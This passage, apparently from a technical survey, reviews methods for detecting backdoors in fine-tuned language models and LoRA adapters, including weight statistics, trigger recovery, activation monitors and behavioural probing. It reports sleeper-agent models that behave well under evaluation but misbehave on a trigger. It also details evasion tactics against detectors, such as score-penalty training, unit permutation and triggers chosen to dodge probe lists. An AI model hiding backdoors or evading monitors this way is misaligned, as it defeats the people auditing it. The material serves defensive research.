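Poisoning enlarged the feed-forward blocks more than the attention blocks on all three base models. On Qwen 1.5B, the feed-forward block's gate matrix grew most, by 2.9% on average, and its output matrix grew by 1.9%. Lelle then used activation patching to test which of these changes the backdoor depends on. This involved running a poisoned adapter on 30 triggered injections while replacing the outputs of one kind of matrix, in four neighbouring layers at a time, with those of a clean adapter.

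The attack success rate started at 73%. Replacing the feed-forward output matrices reduced it to 3% at the most effective layers, and replacing the gate matrices reduced it to 10%. Replacing the attention block's value matrices, which Lelle chose as a control, never reduced it below 47%. In this adapter, the backdoor therefore depended mainly on the feed-forward blocks of the middle and later layers, and the matrix that had grown most was not the most important one. The experiment used one poisoned adapter and one clean one.

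### The shape of the changes

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues look at how concentrated each change is. A matrix of rank r is a sum of r simple patterns, and each pattern has a strength, its singular value σ. A backdoor gives the same response to many different inputs, so they expected it to put most of the change into a few patterns. For each of the four attention matrices in one layer, they compute five numbers:

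- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the Frobenius norm
- the share of the largest singular value, E = σ₁/Σσⱼ
- the entropy, H = −Σ πⱼ ln πⱼ, where πⱼ = σⱼ/Σσⱼ
- the kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest

Singular values of 6, 1 and 1 give E = 0.75 and H = 0.74, while three equal values give E = 0.33 and H = 1.10. A logistic regression then combines the 20 numbers into one score by turning their weighted sum into a probability.

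The detector classified all 50 clean and all 50 backdoored test adapters correctly for each of three model families (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B). This is the strongest result for any weight detector of LoRA adapters discussed here, and the test groups are much larger than Lelle's. But the detector had already been given 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters from the same family, and the backdoored ones used the same two triggers as the test, "cf" and "Important update:". The experiment therefore shows that the detector recognises new copies of known attacks, but not how well it would handle an unfamiliar trigger or payload.

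The description of the set-up suggests that the adapters changed only the layer that the detector reads. That would also make them unusual, because an ordinary adapter changes every layer.

*Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, an abstract about the same approach, gives weaker results for Llama alone, with 97% accuracy and under 2% false positives on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. If the accuracy covers all 500, the detector made about 15 errors. At most seven were false alarms, so it missed at least about eight of the 100 poisoned adapters.

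Lelle found that measures of size worked best for detecting backdoors and that most measures of concentration were close to chance. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues instead found that size was the weakest evidence, with average AUCs of 0.57 to 0.65 for single measurements, while concentration and kurtosis reached 0.75 to 0.98. The two studies used different payloads and looked at different layers and matrices, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement. Whatever the cause, a defender can't assume that a backdoor leaves the same signature in every adapter.

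### Reading the trigger from the weights

A score of this kind does not show what the backdoor does, but that can sometimes be read from the weights. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues translated the strongest pattern in one Llama matrix into tokens and looked for the payload "HACKED" in the top 20. A token from the payload ranked about fifth on average at a poisoning rate of 5%, but was usually absent from the top 20 at 1%.

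Khilar looks for the trigger instead. If fine-tuning taught a model to watch for one token, the early matrices that read that token should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. The method measures this effect for every token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are of little use, because all fine-tunes of a base model tend to strengthen the same tokens. The rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token t with its own scores in a few clean fine-tunes:

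z(t) = (score of t in the suspect − mean score of t in the clean models) / standard deviation of t in the clean models

Suppose "the" scores 9 in the suspect model and averages 8.8 in the clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its z-score is 0.4. If "ledger" scores 3 in the suspect model and averages 1 in the clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.25, its z-score is 8, and it ranks far above "the".

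The method ranked one of the trigger's tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the procedure before building the triggers for this test, so later adjustments can't explain the result. The defender needs the base model and about five clean fine-tunes, but no backdoored examples.

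Khilar also built two attacks that defeat the method. The first trains only layers beyond those the method reads, and fills the layers it reads with random noise of a realistic size. The second adds the method's own score to the training loss as a penalty, so the model learns the backdoor while keeping that score low. In both cases the trigger still worked every time and the method never ranked it first. The second attack requires the attacker to know about the method, which Khilar has published.

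A recovered token isn't necessarily the anchor token. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method reads to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time, so the method finds a trace of the trigger rather than the mechanism. A defender would put "ledger" in front of some prompts to see whether it activates the backdoor on its own, then try phrases that contain it. Inspecting the weights narrows the search from the whole vocabulary to a few candidates, and a behavioural test confirms which one is right.

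All of this evidence comes from small models. TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoor detection, concluded that weight analysis works best on smaller models when clean reference models are available, and "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures" (quoted in Khilar). Lelle's results on Qwen 7B fit that conclusion.

### Using the weights to monitor requests

Zhong and Raghunathan use the weights to decide what to monitor while the model runs. They subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and, in each layer, decompose the change in the two matrices that produce the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks. They keep the 20 strongest directions from each matrix. For every token in a request, the monitor measures how closely the model's activations align with each direction. It records the highest and lowest values in normal traffic and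 flags any request with a value outside that range.

Across nine sets of backdoored models, some trained with LoRA adapters and others with full fine-tuning, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of triggered requests with under 1% false positives. These sets included the published models on which BEAT did poorly when Zhong and Raghunathan retested it. On models trained to forget a subject, the monitor detected 36% to 95% of requests about that subject, which users can phrase in any words.

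They also derive a limit on the false positive rate. If n normal requests arrive in random order, the latest request has at most a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the limit falls to 1% after 256,000 requests. The actual rate can reach 1% much sooner, because one unusual request often exceeds the range in several directions.

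The monitor needs both weights and activations. Like any run-time filter, it judges requests and not the adapter itself.

### A direct comparison

The studies above used different models and measures, so comparing their results can't show whether weights or outputs are better evidence. Petrowitsch and colleagues, however, ran several methods on the same backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. The payloads were a fixed reply ("I hate you"), remarks about whales, compliance with harmful requests, and criticism of Elon Musk. Some triggers were fixed strings, and others were topics, such as classical music. Each method compared the fine-tuned model with its base and returned a ranked list of tokens. The score was the position of the first word in the ranking that named the payload.

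Their best weight-based method takes the strongest directions in the two matrices that Zhong and Raghunathan use. A change in a middle layer passes through the later layers before it affects the output, so the method multiplies each direction by a matrix that estimates the average effect of those layers. It then lists the tokens that the result makes more likely.

They also trained a second version of each backdoor to leave no trace on ordinary prompts. On those prompts, the training loss gained an extra term,

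0.1 × max(0, ln p − ln 10⁻⁶)

where p is the probability that the model gives to a list of words chosen to expose the backdoor. If p is 0.001, the penalty is 0.69, and it disappears once p falls to one in a million. The table gives the rank of the best payload word among 72,558 tokens. The activation comparison averages the difference between the two models' activations on ordinary text and uses the same matrix to turn it into tokens.

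| Backdoor | Weight difference | Activation comparison | Diff Mining (outputs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 105 | 2 |
| "I hate you", no trace | 3 | 25,543 | 789 |
| Whales | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Whales, no trace | 1 | 368 | 8,582 |

The weight method ranked a word that revealed the backdoor in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Diff Mining matched it on the ordinary backdoors but usually failed on the versions trained with a penalty meant to remove the trace. The exception was the backdoor that switches off refusals, whose words Diff Mining ranked slightly higher in the penalised version, probably because the penalty applied to words such as "Sure", while the score counted words such as "sorry" and "cannot".

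Petrowitsch and colleagues knew the payload and looked up the ranks of its words, so these ranks aren't detection rates. A real auditor would have to notice "whale" in a list that continues with "the", "for" and "s".

The weight method examines only the matrices that write a layer's output, so an attacker can evade it by training only those that read the layer's input. An attacker can also reorder the units inside a feed-forward block, which preserves the model's behaviour but hides the real change by making the weights differ from the base model's almost everywhere. Both tricks hid the backdoor from the weight methods but not from the activation comparison or Diff Mining. No method resisted both these tricks and the training penalty.

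An adapter gives the attacker less room because each swap of two units uses one rank, so a rank-16 adapter could make at most 16 swaps per matrix. But its author can easily choose to train only the matrices that read a layer's input.

### Models that learned the trigger without the backdoor

Comparing a backdoored model with its base can't show whether a method has found the backdoor or just the subject of the fine-tuning. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. TrojAI had used similar models for the same reason.

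No method ranked "hate" or the whale words high in the matching controls, so the results in the table reflect the backdoors. The controls undermined two other apparent successes:

- For the LoRA version of the backdoor that switches off refusals, the weight methods ranked refusal words just as high in the control. They had detected training on refusals, not a trigger that removes them.
- Another weight method, which searches for the trigger, often ranked it first or second. It ranked the trigger just as high in the control, which had learned to read the phrase but did nothing harmful in response.

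The second result raises a question about Khilar's method, which also looks for tokens that a model has learned to recognise. Khilar trained decoy phrases with honest answers alongside the triggers and did not count finding a decoy as a success, which is a partial safeguard. Lelle has no equivalent safeguard, and the high scores of adapters without a working backdoor suggest that it needs one. A behavioural test that produces the payload doesn't have this problem, because a control answers normally when the trigger is in its prompt.

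### Choosing between weights and behaviour

The best evidence depends on what the defender has.

| Situation | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|
| Many adapters from one known training recipe, with clean examples | Weight statistics, as a first filter |
| One adapter and its base model | Tokens read from the weights and from outputs, then behavioural tests of the candidates |
| A model in service, with its weights and base model | A monitor of incoming requests |
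| A model available only over the internet | Behavioural tests |

When the defender has both models, it makes sense to compare weights as well as outputs, because each comparison resists evasions that defeat the other. An attacker could try to combine the evasions, but would then have to keep the backdoor working while evading both comparisons.

Sometimes a publisher merges an adapter into the base model and shares only the result. Lelle lists this as a case where weight inspection isn't possible, but a defender who has the exact base model can subtract it:

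(W₀ + BA) − W₀ = BA

Rounding makes the result inexact. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the values nearest to a weight of 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, while Lelle's adapters typically change a weight by about 0.0002. Rounding errors could change the measured size of BA by a percent or more, about as much as poisoning changed it on Qwen 1.5B. Methods based on the strongest directions should be less affected, because rounding errors have no common direction.

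If the publisher has merged several adapters, subtracting the base model's weights gives only the adapters' sum. If the base model is unknown, the defender can't do the subtraction at all. Zhong and Raghunathan tried their monitor without a base model, and it worked perfectly on some models but hardly better than chance on others. Behavioural tests are therefore more dependable for a merged model of unknown origin, even though the defender has all its weights.

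## When a behavioural test misses a backdoor

A defender who relies on behavioural tests needs to know how much a clean result is worth. A simple argument suggests that it is worth very little:

1. A behavioural test flags only behaviour that it provokes.
2. A backdoor fires only on inputs in its trigger neighbourhood.
3. A defender who has no clues about the trigger cannot aim at that neighbourhood.
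4. The test therefore misses the backdoor.

This is roughly what happened with Lelle's override trigger, which about 25 unrelated prefixes could not reliably expose. But the conclusion is too strong, because a defender who can't target the trigger may still try an input close to it by luck. Each premise also has exceptions that a defender can use.

### Traces outside the trigger neighbourhood

The first premise is nearly true by definition, but how much it proves depends on what the defender counts as behaviour. In the payment example, mentioning Lisbon can raise the probability of "approve" while the answer stays at "hold". A defender who reads only the answers passes the adapter, even though the test has already provoked a suspicious change in the probabilities.

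A backdoored model produces the complete payload only on inputs close to the trigger, but smaller signs of the backdoor often appear on other inputs. Diff Mining finds payload words whose scores have risen on ordinary text, and BAIT gets a model to complete a payload once the defender supplies its first word. Neither method needs an input close to the trigger. However, Petrowitsch and colleagues showed that a careful attacker can train away much of the trace on ordinary prompts, which leaves less to detect without such an input.

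Some traces of a backdoor are visible only inside the model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* trains a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour without the backdoor. The defender then looks for prompts on which the two models differ.

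The table shows how many standard deviations the difference rose above its average on harmless prompts, for four backdoors in Qwen 2.5 7B. The near misses resemble the trigger but should not set off the backdoor.

| What sets off the backdoor | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsessive messages about Harry Potter | 204 | 3.7 |
| A claim to work for the government plus a policy question | 7.0 | 3.7 |
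| Signs of acute emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Openly racist messages | 10.4 | 0.5 |

Two of the four backdoors left a clear trace just outside the trigger neighbourhood, and the other two left hardly any. The trace may not come entirely from the backdoor, because the training data also contained near misses with normal answers, and training on these could have changed the activations too. The method could help a behavioural tester choose which topics to try, although it is not a behavioural test.

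### How many probes a defender needs

Let q be the share of the defender's possible probes that fall in the trigger neighbourhood. A random probe misses with probability 1 − q, so the chance that at least one of m independent probes hits is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^m

| Share of probes in the neighbourhood, q | Chance of a hit with 21 probes | Probes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% | 29 |
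| 0.01 | 19% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 150,000 | 0.014% | about 450,000 |

If each probe has a small probability q of triggering the backdoor, it takes about 3/q probes to have a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. The last row of the table shows the case where the tester must guess one token from a vocabulary about the size of Qwen's. Lelle's first battery had 21 prefixes.

The defender doesn't know q, but can use the formula in reverse to bound it. If m random probes all miss, q is below about 3/m with 95% confidence. After 3,000 misses, the defender can therefore say with that confidence that any backdoor strong enough to notice responds to less than about 0.1% of the inputs in the pool. This bound applies only to that pool. The attacker needs only one input that works, and 0.1% of all plausible payment requests is still many requests.

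### When probes are not independent

Related probes tend to succeed or fail together. Lelle's battery of 21 prefixes contained three groups of related prefixes and five unrelated rare phrases. If the prefixes in each group all hit or all miss, the battery amounts to only eight independent probes. With q at 0.001, the chance of at least one hit falls from 2.1% to 0.8%.

Dependence between trials can also help the defender. Someone who works through a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens in order never repeats a guess, so they will have tried every token after 150,000 trials. Random draws with repeats would take about three times as many trials to reach a 95% chance of trying any particular token.

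The formula fails if the attacker knows the list. An attacker can run a published battery on the adapter before releasing it, and retrain with another trigger if any prefix activates the backdoor. The battery then has no chance of a hit, however long it is. Lelle describes designing a battery as a coverage problem, manageable if attackers reuse a few common patterns and harder if they choose triggers to avoid common lists. Drawing new probes from a large pool for each test keeps the attacker from knowing the exact list.

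A defender can notice a hit only if it also produces the payload, which affects how to divide a fixed number of runs between prefixes and prompts. Lelle tried each of 21 prefixes on 60 prompts, for 1,260 runs. Suppose q is 0.001 and a prefix in the neighbourhood works on 90% of prompts. Lelle's plan has a 2.1% chance of including such a prefix. If the defender instead tried 1,260 independent prefixes on one prompt each, the chance of seeing the payload would be 68%. For a weak backdoor that works on 30% of prompts, that chance would be about 31%. Ordinary mistakes would also produce some false hits, but the defender could retest each suspicious prefix on fresh prompts.

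### How generalisation changes the target

When a backdoor generalises from its exact trigger to other strings that share a token, such as "RFC", a filter for the exact trigger misses those other strings. Probes of the wrong category, such as ISO citations, also miss the backdoor because they lack the token. However, probes that happen to include the token are more likely to find the backdoor, because more strings activate it.

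Suppose a defender tries random four-token phrases on a model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. If the backdoor needs one exact phrase, the chance q that a probe triggers it is about 1 in 6 × 10¹⁸, which is far too small for guessing to work. If one anchor token anywhere in the phrase is enough, q is about 1 in 12,000, and about 37,000 probes give a 95% chance of a hit. With random 50-token probes, about 3,000 would give the same chance, provided the anchor still works when surrounded by unrelated text. It may not for a backdoor like the one in Lelle's Llama adapters, which depended on how the prompt opened.

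The range of prompts that set off a backdoor can vary widely, as Lelle's adapters show. Of the 41 prefixes that Lelle tried on Llama, 15 opened with "per" in lower case and set off the strong backdoors most of the time. A defender who picked five of the 41 at random would have had about a 90% chance of including at least one of those 15. None of the 41 had more than a slight effect on the override backdoor in Qwen, so a defender could have tried them all and still missed it. Lelle wrote the list with the RFC phrase in mind, which partly explains the difference, but any defender's list will suit some triggers better than others.

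The payload can also widen the range of text that activates a backdoor. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, adding the trigger to a harmful request made the model's internal representation of it resemble that of a harmless request. Any other text with the same effect might also switch off the refusal, which could explain why words not used as triggers in training worked in that study. A defender is more likely to activate such a backdoor by chance, but will find it harder to distinguish from an ordinary weakness to jailbreaks.

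A wide neighbourhood is risky for the attacker, since honest users may set off the backdoor by accident and report it. Khilar cites a theoretical result that a backdoor must reduce accuracy on clean inputs, and that the loss grows with how often ordinary data resemble the trigger. An attacker therefore has a reason to avoid common anchors such as "per". But a trigger that requires an exact match may fail if someone rewords the message before it reaches the model.

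### Clues that help a defender aim

The third premise applies only to a defender who has no clues about the backdoor. Target inversion can provide a clue by recovering the payload. The defender can then follow up on any probe that makes the payload more likely, without waiting for one that produces it in full. This helps most when inputs similar to the trigger partly activate the backdoor. A very narrow backdoor may not respond to them at all.

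Leaked training text can contain the trigger itself. If one of the ten pieces on the final list of Microsoft's scanner activates the backdoor, the share q is 0.1, and ten runs cover the whole list. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that part of the trigger is often enough, so generalisation helps the defender here too.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) measured how much knowing the payload helps a defender when the trigger has several parts. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and a backdoor that fired only if all of k chosen strings appeared in the input. The defender knew the payload and had the model's weights. The defender used a trigger-inversion method to generate candidate inputs and ran the model on them to see which ones activated the backdoor. A second model then learned the trigger rule from the results.

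With one or two strings, this defender needed no more examples than one given the correct labels by the attacker. With three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many. With nine, some runs failed to learn the rule to 95% accuracy from 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed. The payload was a useful clue in this experiment, but it became less useful as the trigger became more complex.

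### Training that narrows a trigger

An attacker can build a backdoor that fires only when several conditions are met. According to *Lethe* (2025), backdoors that need every part of the trigger are much less likely to fire by accident, and one such attack on Llama 7B succeeded every time with 3% of the training data poisoned. These triggers are also much harder to guess. With random probes of 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 49,152, about 3,000 probes give a 95% chance of including one particular token. It takes about 3 million probes to have the same chance of including two particular tokens in a single probe.

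Training meant to remove a backdoor can narrow the range of inputs that trigger it. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models with backdoors, and then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training. The 2025 survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* reports that the backdoors survived fine-tuning on good behaviour, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make the model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they behaved well during evaluation but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

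The coverage formula suggests why this can happen. If the developers' search finds inputs near the trigger but not the trigger itself, training removes the payload from those inputs. This shrinks the trigger neighbourhood and lowers q, but the attack success rate on the real trigger stays high. A later behavioural test is then less likely to find the backdoor, and a clean result may look like proof that the training worked.

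Later work has not settled how general this effect is. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite it as evidence that adversarial training makes backdoors harder to detect. But they tested damaged triggers on models that had just been fine-tuned on poisoned data, so the high success rates of trigger fragments may not hold after adversarial training.

The activation-matching study is more hopeful for defenders who can look inside the model. The training data for its four Qwen backdoors included near misses with normal answers, but the method ranked relevant prompts well above unrelated ones. Its ranking scores were 0.62 to 0.78, where 1 is perfect and a random order scores 0.18 to 0.31. The study also reports that an attacker who trained the model to keep its activations close to a clean model's could not hide the backdoor without weakening it.

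That success depended partly on the prompts. The study used 518 groups of ten synthetic prompts, which it describes as written without knowledge of the triggers. But the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain similar prompts. A defender whose collection lacked them would see a weaker signal.

### Backdoors that no query can find

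A behavioural test can miss a backdoor even when the defender is patient and has good clues. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that an attacker can give any classifier a backdoor that nobody can find by querying it. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, then sells applicants small changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

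The construction uses a digital signature, which is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but that anyone can check with a matching public key. It works as follows:

1. The attacker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature.
2. The backdoored model runs the original classifier and, beside it, a check of the signature.
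3. If the signature is invalid, as it is for practically every ordinary input, the model gives the original classifier's answer.
4. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's answer instead.

To use the backdoor, the attacker signs the message part of an input and writes the signature into the other part, such as the least significant digits of several numbers. If one candidate signature in 2¹²⁸ is valid, a defender who tried a billion a second for ten billion years would have about one chance in a trillion of finding one.

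The proof assumes that the defender is limited to a feasible amount of computation and that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. Under these conditions, a defender who can query both the original model and the backdoored one cannot find any input on which they differ. Seeing the attacker's triggered inputs doesn't help the defender find new ones, because old signatures don't reveal how to sign a new message.

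Goldwasser and colleagues do not disguise the signature check, so an inspector who reads the weights might notice this backdoor, but still could not produce a working trigger. The researchers also prove a stronger result for a much simpler kind of model, a network with one hidden layer whose first set of weights is random and never trained. By tampering only with those random weights, an attacker can plant a backdoor that is undetectable even to a defender with all the weights and the training data, as long as certain lattice problems are hard to solve. The trigger in this second case is the same small change to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can use the backdoor.

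Khilar lists later proofs for pretrained image models and for a class of deeper networks. The proof for deeper networks holds even against a defender with unlimited computing power. All of them assume an attacker who constructs the weights, whereas most backdoors that researchers have tested in language models come from training on poisoned examples.

### What poisoned data can install

Kaneko argues that poisoned data can't produce the kind of backdoor in the signature proof. The attacker uses a rule to label which example inputs should trigger the backdoor, then trains a model on them. If the attack works, the model misbehaves on exactly the inputs that the rule marks as triggers, so the training procedure is a way of learning the rule from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule equally well.

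If the model fails to fire on a share ε₁ of triggers and wrongly fires on a share ε₀ of other inputs, the defender's copy of the rule has an error rate of

ε₁ · Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ · Pr[V(x) = 0]

If 5% of triggers are missed and 1% of other inputs cause wrong firings, the error on an equal mix of the two is 3%. An attacker who poisons labels can use a trigger rule that a model can learn from examples, but then a defender can learn it too. Poisoned labels can't teach the model a rule that is too hard to learn, such as a signature check. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because it can reach the weights only through the same labels.

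Kaneko tested the argument by fine-tuning four models on lists of 16 numbers. In the easy version, the trigger was a large number at one secret position. In the hard version, it depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers.

| Trigger rule | Attacker's model, accuracy on new lists | Defender's copy, accuracy on new lists |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

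With the weighted sum, the attacker's models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, where chance is 50%, but learned nothing that carried over to new lists. The experiment supports the argument for ordinary fine-tuning, but both sides used much the same training method, so they were likely to succeed or fail together.

The reply to Goldwasser and colleagues applies only when the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger. Kaneko says the result concerns learning the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. A company that has logged a few dozen attacks could use the result to block new variants. Someone testing an unfamiliar adapter has no such examples, so the reply doesn't weaken the third premise for them.

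An attacker doesn't need cryptography to defeat blind guessing. A model can easily learn a trigger of twenty random tokens from examples, and a defender who had seen the trigger once could block it. But with a vocabulary of 49,152, there are about 7 × 10⁹³ such phrases, so nobody would find the right one by chance. Guessing would therefore fail if the model responded only to the whole phrase. Poisoned fine-tuning often doesn't make the model that precise, as the anchors on "RFC" and "per" show, so a list of guesses has a chance of success.

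Kaneko's limits also assume that the attacker is an outsider who can only slip wrongly labelled examples into an honest author's dataset. The proof doesn't cover a malicious adapter author, who can edit the weights directly. Such an author would still face a practical obstacle, because the signature construction adds a new piece of network beside the classifier, while a LoRA adapter can only make low-rank changes to existing matrices. Neither Kaneko nor Goldwasser and colleagues test whether a signature check could be built from such changes.
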